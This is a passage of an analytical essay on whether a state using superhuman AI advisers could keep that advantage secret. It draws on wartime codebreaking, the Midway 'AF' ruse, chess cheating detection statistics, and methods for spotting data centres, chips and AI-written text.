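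Partial use of AI may therefore differ from partial use of Ultra. The Allies had to decide which decrypts to act on. An AI's owner might act on nearly all of its ordinary advice and ignore only the recommendations that no human adviser would plausibly have made.

### Revealing a capability in order to deter

So far we have assumed that the owner wants to keep the advantage hidden, but a secret capability cannot deter anyone. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country. The device works, but it does not deter the Americans because the Soviets have not yet told them about it.

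Real secret capabilities are harder to manage than the one in the film, because many of them stop working once the enemy learns of them. In the 1960s the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully, and it kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets responded, and the Americans needed years to recover some of what they lost.

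Scholars have mostly argued that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, disagree for long peacetime competitions, where impressing a rival may be more useful than surprising it in a war that may never come. They expect the choice to depend on how unique the capability is and how well the adversary could respond. A state should hide a capability that it could not replace and that the adversary could easily counter, but it can risk revealing one that others could duplicate or that the adversary would be slow to counter. *Conceal or Reveal?* tests this on American anti-submarine warfare in the Cold War and finds that the record fits.

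Green and Long give an example of concealing a capability and an example of revealing one. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so the Americans said nothing. In 1983, by contrast, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air-defence conversations to show that Moscow was lying. The ability to intercept them was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

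Sometimes a state can show what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding them false technical information. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI similarly announced that their models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, but did not describe the attacks. Their announcement was a warning rather than a threat.

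A state may prefer to keep its strength secret even when it could easily prove it. In 1862, during the American Civil War, a Confederate officer let the Union commander at Munfordville, Kentucky, ride along his lines and count the guns, and the commander surrendered. Lindsey argues in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that this does not happen more often because an enemy who knows a state's strength can prepare for it.

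An example with invented numbers shows how this can lead to war. Suppose a state has a 60 per cent chance of beating an unprepared enemy and a 40 per cent chance of beating a prepared one, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. If the state hides its plan and fights, it can expect 0.6 − 0.1, or half the prize. If it reveals the plan, the two sides can avoid war and split equally what it would have destroyed, but the enemy can now prepare, so they bargain on the basis of a 40 per cent chance and the state gets 0.4. The state therefore keeps its plan secret and fights, although the war destroys a fifth of the prize.

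By Green and Long's two tests, a state loses less by revealing a covert lead in AI analysis than by revealing that it has broken a cipher. A lead of a few months is unlikely to stay unique, and the rival has no single weakness to repair. However, Green and Long's critics have raised another risk, the spread of technology, which Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate in *Correspondence*. With AI, a demonstration might be enough to speed up this spread, because rivals would learn that such a system is possible and worth paying for.

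The owner's purpose should matter more than either test. A state that fears a surprise attack may want its neighbour to believe that an AI would spot the preparations, since the neighbour might then give up the plan. In a trade negotiation, revealing an AI advantage would only put the other side on its guard. A government could therefore sensibly publicise its use of AI for early warning while keeping its use in negotiations secret.

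Any government can claim to have a brilliant AI, so a government that revealed its advantage would still have to convince sceptical generals in the neighbouring country. It could try to prove the claim by giving sealed forecasts to a neutral country, to be opened after the events. It would have to reveal the failures too, or the neighbour would assume that it had picked out the successes. If the forecasts concerned the neighbour's own moves, the neighbour's intelligence service could study them to find out what had made those moves predictable.

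## Could a rival detect superhuman advice from results alone?

A rival that sees only results could detect the effect of superhuman advice if the advice greatly raised a state's success rate, or if the two sides competed hundreds of times. A moderate improvement could look like luck for years. Even if the improvement were clear, the rival could not tell from results whether the cause was AI, a spy or better diplomats. Detection is much easier for someone who can also see the individual decisions, as chess officials can when they check whether a player got secret help from a computer.

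### How many contests it would take

Suppose a state normally succeeds in 50 per cent of its contests with other governments, such as trade disputes and border talks, and a hidden AI raises this to 60 per cent. A rival counts the successes. It wants no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80 per cent chance of an alarm if the AI exists. (Statisticians call this a one-sided 5 per cent test with 80 per cent power.) The number of contests it needs is

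n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where p₀ is the normal success rate and p₁ is the rate with AI. The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to 5 per cent and 80 per cent. With rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the sum in the numerator is 1.235. Dividing it by 0.1 and squaring gives about 153 contests. An unaided state would win 76 or 77 of these on average, and the rival would raise the alarm at about 87.

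A hidden AI can remain unlikely even after an alarm. The chance of an alarm is 80 per cent if the state has the AI and 5 per cent if it doesn't, so an alarm is 16 times as likely with the AI. If the rival initially put the chance of a hidden AI at 1 per cent, an alarm should raise its estimate to only about 14 per cent.

The rival could instead update its odds that the true success rate is 60 per cent rather than 50 after every contest. Each success is 1.2 times as likely at 60 per cent as at 50, so it multiplies the odds by 1.2. Each failure multiplies them by 0.8. If the true rate is 60 per cent, the logarithm of the odds rises by an average of 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.0201, per contest. If the rival starts at odds of 1:99, the logarithm has to rise by ln 99, or about 4.595, to reach even odds, which takes about 228 contests on average.

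| Success rate with AI | Contests for the 5 per cent test | Average contests to reach even odds from 1 to 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 per cent | 616 | 917 |
| 60 per cent | 153 | 228 |
| 70 per cent | 37 | 56 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many contests. If two governments have 20 comparable contests a year, the rival needs nearly eight years to run the test for a 60 per cent success rate and more than eleven to reach even odds, but known leads in AI last for months. With one year's results, the rival would need to see 15 successes out of 20 to keep false alarms below 5 per cent, and a state with a 60 per cent success rate would reach 15 only about one time in eight.

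### Why diplomacy is harder than the formula suggests

The formula works only if the contests are independent and comparable and the rival knows the normal success rate. In diplomacy, usually none of these conditions holds.

Ten disputes in the same year may share a foreign minister, an ally and an oil price, so they tend to go well or badly together. If the correlation between results from the same year is 0.2, ten disputes give only as much information as 3.6 independent ones. The rival would then need about 430 disputes instead of 153.

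Nobody publishes a country's normal success rate either. A rival that estimates this rate from past contests needs about 305 from before the suspected change and another 305 from after it. Assuming the wrong rate is worse. If ordinary improvements have already raised the country's success rate to 55 per cent and the rival still assumes 50, the 153-contest test will give a false alarm about 35 per cent of the time.

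Comparing cases is difficult because a well-advised government chooses its contests differently. It may drop claims its AI rates as hopeless, which raises its success rate. Or it may ask for more in every negotiation and still succeed half the time, so its gains grow while its success rate stays the same. A rival that counts only wins and losses would miss this second kind of improvement.

The more places a rival looks, the more false alarms it gets. A service that applies a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate to 40 governments should expect two alarms even if none of them has a hidden AI. The chance of getting 12 heads in 12 coin tosses, for example, is 1 in 4,096, but when Rosenthal (2025) repeatedly simulated 10,000 tosses in *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess*, about 70 per cent of the simulations had a run of at least 12 heads.

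### Luck, a spy or better staff

A rival that has ruled out luck still has to find the cause of the state's success. Suppose it starts with an 86 per cent chance that nothing has changed, 10 per cent that the state has better staff, 3 per cent that it has a spy, and 1 per cent that it has a hidden AI. Each of these changes would raise the state's success rate from 50 to 60 per cent. The rival then sees enough results to favour the higher rate by 99 to 1.

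The probability that nothing has changed falls to 6 per cent. The probability of better staff rises to 67 per cent and that of a spy to 20 per cent, but that of AI rises to only 7 per cent. More results of the same kind could never raise the probability of AI above 1 in 14, because better staff, a spy and AI would each make those results equally likely.

The rival has to find results that fit some explanations better than others. If the state's gains stop when the rival moves its messages to a new channel, a spy or a broken cipher becomes more likely. If the state starts getting better results on fishing, debt and arms control in the same month, a single spy or gifted negotiator becomes less likely. But splitting the record this way leaves fewer contests for each comparison, which makes luck harder to rule out.

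### How chess officials look for computer help

Chess is the best-measured comparison. Ordinary software now plays better than any human, so a player who secretly consults it resembles a government with a hidden adviser. Players also have ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose, and these provide a known baseline for their skill that diplomacy lacks.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed the method that FIDE, the International Chess Federation, uses to detect cheating. A chess program, or engine, first scores the possible moves in each position the player faced. Oxera's *Computer move?* explains that the method then uses two measures of skill, which are how well a player distinguishes between moves of nearly equal quality and how reliably the player avoids bad ones. Using the values of these measures that are typical for the player's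 rating, the method gives every legal move a probability. The University at Buffalo's *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* compares this to painting the moves on a 1,000-sided die, with more sides for the more likely moves.

Adding up the probabilities of the engine's first choices gives the number of times the player should match the engine. The z-score measures how far the actual number is from this:

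z = (M − Σrᵢ) / √(Σrᵢ(1 − rᵢ)),

where M is the number of matches and rᵢ is the predicted chance of a match in position i. For example, a player rated about 2100 should match the engine on about 50 moves in 100, give or take 5. Seventy matches would give a z-score of 4, which an honest player should reach about once in 30,000 times.

*Prof. Regan's statistical system* (Regan, 2025) treats 2.5 as the lowest score that strongly supports other evidence of cheating at chess, and 5 as the level at which statistics alone might justify a judgment. FIDE prize events produce nearly 100,000 player records a year, so about three honest players a year should score 4 or more by chance. When a quick screening test flags a player, the slower full test most often finds that the player faced unusually clear-cut positions. Similarly, a foreign minister may have a long run of correct decisions because the decisions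 were easy.

How strongly a score suggests cheating also depends on how common cheating is. Regan estimates that about one player in 5,000 to 10,000 cheats in person, but about one in 50 online. If a test wrongly flags one honest player in 1,000, and one player in 10,000 cheats, it will flag about ten honest players for every cheat. No comparable estimate exists for how many governments have hidden AI.

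Honest players also get high scores. Oxera cites a study of 120,000 games played before 2005, when engine help was nearly impossible to get. The method would have flagged at least 92 of the players. A fast-improving teenager can play far above an out-of-date rating, just as a foreign ministry can improve after it replaces its staff.

A winning streak can look suspicious when people judge it without a baseline. In November 2023 the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik questioned a run of 46 fast online games in which Hikaru Nakamura won 45 and drew one. Nakamura's opponents were much weaker, however, and Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, calculated from the ratings that he had a 2.9 per cent chance of such a score. Given that result, the chance that he was honest is 99.65 per cent if one player in 10,000 cheats, and 93.5 per cent if one in 500 does. The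 calculation understates the chance that he was honest, because it assumes that a cheat would have been certain to get this score.

Rosenthal reached a similar conclusion from 57,421 of Nakamura's games. Once he allowed for the players' ratings, the result of one game barely helped predict the next. He could therefore treat the games as independent, and he found that the long streaks were about what chance would produce. The website that hosted the games requested the study and supplied the data, but the separate calculation by Maharaj and his colleagues supports Rosenthal's conclusion.

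False accusations can also harm the accuser. In July 2026 FIDE announced a two-year ban for Kramnik, with the second year suspended, over his public statements about other players. Its ethics commission objected to his casting suspicion on players publicly without enough verification. It did not rule on whether his statistical method was sound, because he had not fully disclosed it.

### Why occasional help is so hard to find

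A simplified version of Regan's calculation shows why cheats who use an engine sparingly are hard to catch. Suppose a player copies the engine on a share f of moves, and would have matched it on half of those moves anyway. After n moves, the z-score averages f√n. A player who copies every move reaches a score of 4 after 16 moves, within one game. A player who copies one move in ten needs 1,600 moves, and one who copies one in twenty needs 6,400, or 160 games of 40 moves each.

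A few moves can still be very valuable. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) measured this by having a chess engine play against itself at the level of a moderately skilled amateur. A much stronger engine could step in for White a fixed number of times per game. Each result is the average score over a million games, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Help for White | Average score |
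|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| One move at a random time | 0.512 |
| Five moves at random times | 0.585 |
| One well-timed move | 0.71 |
| Two well-timed moves | 0.82 |

The best policy was to help only when the expected gain from doing so now was at least as large as the expected gain from waiting for a better moment. Axelrod's owner of a secret resource faces the same choice. Humans waste more good positions than engines do, so Keren estimates that one well-timed move would raise a human player's average to about 0.63. That estimate is rough and nobody has tested it on people, but it suggests that a government could gain a lot by consulting its AI on the one or two decisions that matter most in a negotiation.

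Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, simulated how many assisted moves a detector can miss. The player made 40 moves in each game, and each match had 40 games. Their detector caught almost no one who used five or fewer assisted moves per game. It caught 15 per cent of cheats at eight moves, 79 per cent at twelve and all of them at twenty. Keren's one or two moves per game are far below the number at which this detector starts to catch cheats.

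Their detector also addresses a weakness in Regan's formula. A cheat could use the engine in the hardest positions and deliberately play worse in easy ones, so that the total number of moves matching the engine's stays normal. The z-score would be the same as an honest player's. Turk and Polson look instead at the order of events, particularly whether good moves tend to follow difficult positions. Over 40 games, this caught 61 per cent of simulated cheats whose totals looked honest. But the simulated cheats followed the pattern the detector looks for, and real ones may not.

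The detector multiplies its running total of evidence after every game, much as the rival multiplies its odds after every contest, and raises the alarm when the total reaches 100. This keeps the chance of ever accusing an honest player below 1 per cent, however long the monitoring continues. A government that checked a rival's record every month would need a similar safeguard. The detector's speed follows the same logic as the 228-contest figure. Dividing the logarithm of 100 by the average growth in evidence per game predicted that catching the most blatant cheats would take 14.7 games, and half of those it caught took 14 games or fewer.

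Results can sometimes reveal a careful cheat whose moves look normal. If one hint per game raises a player's score from 0.51 to 0.63, someone who counts wins and losses needs about 105 games to notice. But the player's rating will also rise by about 90 points, until the new results look normal for the new rating. Regan's method would then compare the cheat with stronger players. A government that has used a hidden AI for years is similarly protected, because its rivals' idea of its normal performance already includes the AI.

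Some suspected cases of cheating in chess therefore remain unresolved. Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, quit a tournament in 2022 after losing to Hans Niemann, and later accused him of cheating. Regan found Niemann's play within the expected range for his rating, according to TIME, but did not exonerate him. Oxera notes that the method is poorly suited to detecting occasional help at the top level, where a player may need it only once or twice in a game.

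### What makes detection easier

A large advantage is hard to hide over many contests. At the end of 2016, an unknown player called Master began beating the world's best players of the board game Go on two websites. According to the European Go Federation's *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo*, suspicion that Master was a program grew with each win, and the streak reached 60. Even a player with a 90 per cent chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row only about once in 550 attempts. Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players* reports that the head of Google DeepMind then confirmed that Master was a new version of the company's Go program, AlphaGo.

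CICERO, the Diplomacy-playing program, had a smaller advantage and went undetected. SciTechDaily reports that it passed as human against 82 players in its 40 anonymous games. It won often but not always, and players could blame a loss on their allies. They also had less reason to suspect a machine than the Go players or the forewarned players in the later independent test did.

Several governments could speed up detection by pooling their records. Forty countries that had each faced the suspected state four times would together have records of 160 contests. But they would have to agree on what counts as a success and admit to one another how often they had lost.

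A few strange decisions that turn out right can be stronger evidence of hidden insight than hundreds of ordinary results. Suppose a navy sends its only ship to the right one of 20 equally likely patches of sea. The chance of this is 5 per cent by luck and, say, 50 per cent with a hidden source of insight. Each correct choice multiplies the odds that the navy has such a source by 10, while an ordinary success multiplies them by only 1.2. Two in a row would raise a rival's estimate of those odds from 1 to 99 to slightly better than even, about as much as 228 ordinary contests would. But the rival couldn't tell from this whether the source was AI or a spy. The German navy had evidence of this kind and still settled on the wrong cause.

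Seeing the decisions themselves would help a rival most. A chess game gives one result but about 40 decisions, each of which an engine can check. Similarly, a rival that obtained a foreign ministry's internal papers could list the ministry's options for each decision, estimate what experienced diplomats would have chosen, and use its own AI to find the best option. If the ministry chose the best option much more often than diplomats normally would, it might have had help from AI.

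A chess official has an engine at least as good as the cheat's, but the rival's AI is, by assumption, worse than the one it is looking for. The rival might therefore mistake a brilliant decision for an error, as people might have done with some of Diplodocus's moves. Once its own models caught up, the rival could run them on the ministry's old decisions and might discover an advantage that had already ended.

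### Planted information and the "AF" message

A rival can create evidence instead of waiting for it, by planting a false fact where only someone with secret access would find it and watching for a reaction. The American navy used a related trick before the Battle of Midway in 1942, though to find out what a code word meant rather than whether someone was listening.

That spring, American codebreakers could read parts of the Japanese navy's main code and knew that Japan planned to attack a place it called "AF". Joseph Rochefort's team at Pearl Harbor believed AF was Midway, a small American base in the Pacific. Some officials in Washington thought it might be Samoa, Hawaii or the American west coast. According to NSA's *Water Shortage* (2021), Admiral Nimitz could not commit his limited forces on a hunch.

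Jasper Holmes, one of Rochefort's analysts, knew about Midway's water supply and the undersea cable that connected the island to Hawaii. He suggested using the cable, which the Japanese could not overhear, to tell Midway to report by ordinary radio that its water equipment had broken down. Another analyst expected Japanese listeners on Wake Island to pick up the radio report and pass it to Tokyo. On 22 May an American station in Melbourne published a translated Japanese report that the air unit at AF had only enough water for two weeks.

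Parker recalls in *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway* that he had once written that no direct evidence of the episode existed, because he could not find the order in the navy's files. Donald Showers, a young officer who had sat at the next desk, then sent him an eyewitness account. Parker concludes that the Melbourne report ended the argument. Nimitz moved his carriers to wait north-east of Midway, and Weadon's *The Battle of Midway* describes how American dive-bombers sank all four main Japanese carriers.

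The trick worked because the planted fact was specific, nobody would have reported it by chance, and the Americans could see the reaction by reading Japanese messages. A government looking for a spy or a broken cipher can do the same. The German navy, for example, could have sent a message about a false rendezvous. Suppose enemy aircraft appear there half the time if the enemy is reading the cipher, and 1 per cent of the time if not. Starting from odds of 1 to 99 that the cipher is broken, the government would need about three such tests on average to reach even odds. An enemy can weaken the tests by sending patrols to several places at once, as the Allies did in the Mediterranean.

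Planting false facts is much worse at detecting skilled inference than at detecting a spy or codebreaker. A spy or codebreaker may pass on a planted fact however unlikely it is, so the tester can choose one that nobody could have guessed. But an AI that works from public evidence never sees the planted fact. If a government puts a false minimum price in a diplomatic cable, an AI that estimates the price from budgets and past deals will give the same answer as before.

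To test for inference, the rival would have to scatter false clues in public that were so subtle only a very good analyst would connect them. It might place unusual hospital orders in one province, book trains in another and cancel leave in a third, then see whether the other government prepares for a mobilisation. It would first need to try the clues on its own analysts and AI to learn how hard they were to connect. If a government with a hidden AI visibly reacted 30 per cent of the time, and one without it 10 per cent, the rival would need about 30 tests on average to reach even odds that the AI existed. Each test would need a new and convincing set of clues, and could start a crisis if the other government believed the mobilisation was real.

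The lack of a reaction would be hard to interpret too. The other government might have missed the clues, or its leader might have seen the warning and decided to wait. The government might also have used an exceptionally good AI to find that nobody was moving fuel or ammunition, and concluded that the clues were false, so a government with the best AI could react to the test in the same way as one with none.

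## Which signs other than results could betray the advantage?

Some signs appear before any results. A government that relies on AI analysts has to buy or rent chips, supply them with electricity and data, and employ people who know how to use them. It may also start to collect different material, answer proposals faster or stay unusually calm in a crisis. A rival can observe some of these signs, but most show only that the government uses AI, as every major state does by late 2026.

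The physical signs depend on whether someone is training a model or running it. Training the best models takes tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, can take far fewer. The two can happen in different places and under different owners, so an intelligence service could run a model that a company trained openly for ordinary customers.

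### The electricity that 10,000 AI analysts need

Suppose an intelligence service runs 10,000 AI analysts day and night, each producing 50 tokens a second, or more than 2,000 words a minute. Together they produce 500,000 tokens a second. If one chip produces 1,000 tokens a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, the service needs 500 chips and 0.7 megawatts of power.

Going by published figures, the answer depends mostly on how much each analyst has to read before writing. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated how fast Nvidia's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could together run Kimi K2.6, a leading model that anyone can download. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request contains 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if each contains 128,000, about the length of a novel.

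The table shows these totals divided by the number of chips, assuming 3 kilowatts per chip. That figure follows from a rule in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which multiplies the chip's rated power, here about 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, by 1.74 for the other computer equipment and by 1.4 for cooling and other overheads.

| Tokens each analyst reads before writing 1,000 | Tokens written per second per chip | Chips needed | Power, with cooling |
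|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5,900 | 85 | 0.3 MW |
| 25,000 | 1,800 | 280 | 0.8 MW |
| 128,000 | 150 | 3,400 | 10 MW |

These figures are rough. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, measured a peak of 12,587 tokens a second per chip on a closely related model with 8,000-token requests. If that figure includes input as well as output tokens, only about 1,400 of them are output, and the service would need about 360 chips instead of 85. A secret model might also use ten times as much power as Kimi, which would raise the heaviest use in the table to 100 MW.

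The computers at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, draw 1,037 MW. The heaviest use in the table would add about 1 per cent to that, and the lighter ones less than a tenth of 1 per cent. AI data centres typically average 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity, so normal variation at one large site could hide the power drawn by 10,000 secret analysts.

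A small separate site would be almost as hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, because their cooling equipment looks out of place on buildings of that size. At 1 MW, the cooling units look like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 0.1 MW, the whole data centre fits in a 12-metre container.

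The 10 MW figure comes from one small test, in which a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records would help them only a little, because there are so many data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 worldwide that draw more than 0.1 MW. China alone had 633 large ones in 2023, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025).

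### How outsiders find a training site

Training is much easier to see. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw about 150 MW. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.

Epoch AI finds such sites by combining news reports, building permits and satellite images. Its staff look for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation beside a large building. They can estimate the site's power from the number and size of the cooling fans. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit. They have also made mistakes, such as putting a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at an impossible 1.5 GW because they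 had misidentified the type of cooling.

The public database covered 13 large American sites when it began, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026 it covered 96 sites, with an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, though the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 per cent. Some of the sites are in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a data centre in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7 per cent of the computing power of the largest American site.

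The database still has large gaps. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet a single one can house tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI also often can't tell who is renting a site's computers, which is the main thing a rival would want to know. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite pictures as one method among several, because satellite pictures and companies' own publications each leave out something that another source can supply.

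A state could try to hide its training site underground or underwater. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) estimate in *Superintelligence Strategy* that building underground would take three to five times as long as usual. The work above ground would still be visible. Defense One (2021) reported that outside analysts had used AI to track the construction workers around an underground hall at Iran's Natanz nuclear site and estimate when Iran would finish it.

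Teague and colleagues consider an underwater site possible but unlikely. Waste heat from a working site would rarely show at the surface, but the builders would need large steel pressure vessels and cable-laying ships. Only 20 to 30 ships worldwide may be suitable, and observers can follow their radio signals. Repairs would also be a problem, because many common faults in large chip clusters need someone to unplug a part or clean a cable. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. A service that only runs a finished model, though, can move the work to other chips when one fails.

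Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined effort could hide a site with 10,000 chips and perhaps, with difficulty, one with 100,000. Finding such a site would show that somebody was probably building a powerful model in secret, but not whether an intelligence service was using the model to read intercepts or plan negotiations.

### What the power supply gives away

An inspector with access to a data centre could measure how its power use changes from moment to moment. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a probe on the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and took ten million readings a second. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models new to it. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. After they prepared the software for such disguises,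 it detected the training at least 99 per cent of the time for three of the four.

A power meter outside the building would be easier to fool. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three detection rules, partly with simulated loads, and all five kinds of non-training load were classified as training. One was ordinary inference with requests arriving in regular bursts. Two of the rules also missed one form of real training, in which the chips do not work in step, about half the time.

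Even a perfect power meter would do little to reveal that AI was being used for intelligence analysis. It could show that the chips were running a model, but not what the questions were about.

### What treaty inspectors would look for

Most research on finding secret AI projects comes from people who want states to be able to check that others are keeping an international agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its proposals to uses of thousands of chips for several months, so that inspectors leave smaller activities alone. The proposals would probably cover the use with 3,400 chips in the table, but not the two lighter ones.

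Three of the six methods Baker and colleagues propose rely on equipment in or near the chips, so they work only on chips that inspectors know about. The other three are whistleblowing, staff interviews, and espionage. These could expose a small analytic project as well as a large training run, and could reveal the purpose of either. But Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowing depends on how many people take part and how loyal they are. Training a leading model takes a large staff, whereas a few dozen trusted officials might be enough to use one.

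Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest looking for a powerful model's effects on the economy or the armed forces. They expect this to work when a country uses the model widely, but warn that AI research and cyber operations could remain hidden. Strategic advice could probably remain hidden too, because it produces neither goods nor new weapons. Scher and Thiergart also expect models that an organisation keeps for its own use to be harder to monitor than public ones.

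Hendrycks and colleagues, who are concerned with a much larger danger, argue that states will sabotage any rival that seems close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and that fear of sabotage will deter states from trying to build it. States would therefore need to know about each other's projects. The paper expects that satellites could easily observe a giant government-run project in the American desert, and it proposes inspections so that nobody attacks data centres that only serve consumers. A consumer data centre where an intelligence service rented chips would look like one of these harmless sites.

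### Buying chips and data

Sellers of AI chips know who bought them, and the exporting government may know too. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips or their memory, which makes large orders easier to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had matched 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced chips to the company that owned them. They expect further research to leave about a million unaccounted for. The heaviest use in the table needs 3,400 chips, about a third of 1 per cent of that million.

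A purchase of this size also has many innocent explanations. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that other users include smaller AI companies and developers of models for biology, images and online recommendations. A service can also rent chips or move its existing ones to new work instead of buying more. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimated that OpenAI could run the equivalent of seven million workers on tasks that AI can do, 700 times the 10,000 analysts in the example.

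Public contracts may help a rival connect separate purchases. The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes a system, like those banks use against money laundering, that would combine scattered records to show who has computing power. It mentions a tool that estimates a whole country's capacity by searching a government procurement website. Such methods could expose a hidden data centre, but a ministry's order for 280 chips would probably look like other ministries' orders.

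Bulk purchases of data could betray the advantage, because AI can read far more than people can. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, commercial satellites photographed millions of square kilometres a day in 2024, while one analyst could review only about 100. A service that bought pictures of 500,000 square kilometres a day would need 5,000 analysts to examine them all. If it employed 300, the seller could guess that software was examining most of the pictures, or that most went unexamined.

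The seller would not learn how good the software was. Farmers, insurers and mapmakers buy similar pictures, and a service can hide its interest by using a front company or ordering pictures of a whole region instead of one port. An unusual purchase, such as ten years of hospital tenders from a neighbour's border provinces, is more revealing because few buyers would want it. But the tenders in the earlier example were free on the internet, so the only trace might be a large download in a website's records.

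### Collecting different things and hiring different people

Better analysis can change what is worth collecting. Poulson's *The next year of AI target analysis* reports that Steven Sloss, who manages Anthropic's products for the US government, wondered whether intelligence agencies could follow a tank continuously from the factory to the field instead of looking at it three times a year with an expensive satellite. A service that believed its AI could use such continuous coverage might order frequent, ordinary pictures of places it had previously ignored.

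A rival could track an intelligence service's satellites and count how often they passed overhead, though it might not know where the cameras were pointing. It could also notice fewer reconnaissance flights or fewer attempts to recruit spies, if AI let the service use its archive to answer questions that used to require new collection. But cheaper satellites, a new crisis or a budget cut could also cause any of these changes. The service could hide them by keeping up its old routine, though it would then be using aircraft and satellites for collection it no longer needed.

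A service that stops collecting something valuable has either found a substitute or made a serious mistake. This sign is useful because it depends on what the service thinks its AI can do, whereas anyone can buy chips just because other governments are buying them.

Hiring leaves a more public record. A rival can read job advertisements, follow researchers' careers online and notice who no longer attends conferences. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. A group of AI researchers who suddenly stopped publishing might attract similar attention. But companies already keep much of their AI research secret, so a lack of publications is less unusual now.

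People who build a model are also easier to notice than people who only use one. An intelligence service with access to a company's model may need no famous researchers. It could retrain desk officers who already have security clearance, and its new AI department would look like those that other agencies have announced. A fall in the number of translators would show only that software was translating, which ordinary commercial models can also do.

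### Faster replies, machine-like prose and unexplained calm

Diplomats often know how long another ministry takes to answer, but speed alone is poor evidence of superior advice. If a ministry that used to take nine days to reply to a draft treaty now takes two, the cause might be commercial AI that translates and summarises, or a new minister who has removed three layers of approval. Even older software can speed up the work, as the American system in Iraq did in 2007.

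A detailed reply within an hour to an unexpected proposal is harder to explain than a quick reply to an expected one, because the ministry could not have prepared it in advance. The ministry can hide its speed by delaying the reply, but in a fast-moving crisis the delay could do more harm than revealing the advantage. A rival should therefore pay most attention to speed when time is short.

Anyone can measure how much of the text in official documents comes from language models, because models use some words and phrases more often than people do. Suppose a phrase appears in 1 per cent of sentences that officials write themselves and 11 per cent of sentences that a model writes. If it appears in 3 per cent of a ministry's sentences, the model wrote about a fifth of them, because (3 − 1) / (11 − 1) = 0.2. Real methods combine many words and work better on thousands of documents than on one.

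Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this approach in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*. They estimated that by late 2024, models had written or modified nearly 14 per cent of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24 per cent in corporate ones. Both figures were close to zero before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

These measurements show adoption of AI. A press officer who uses a free chatbot leaves the same kind of trace as one who uses a secret model, and neither trace reveals who advised the minister. The best analysis may never appear in public documents. A ministry that wanted to remove the trace could ask its staff to rewrite the text or have its model imitate their style.

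Unexplained confidence or restraint is the most direct sign of the advantage. A leader whose AI predicts that a hostile general is bluffing may leave the army in its barracks while everyone else expects war. A negotiator who trusts an estimate of the other side's limit may wait without seeming worried, as Hughes did in 1921. Rivals can see this behavior before the outcome is known, and so can allies who ask for help and receive only reassurance.

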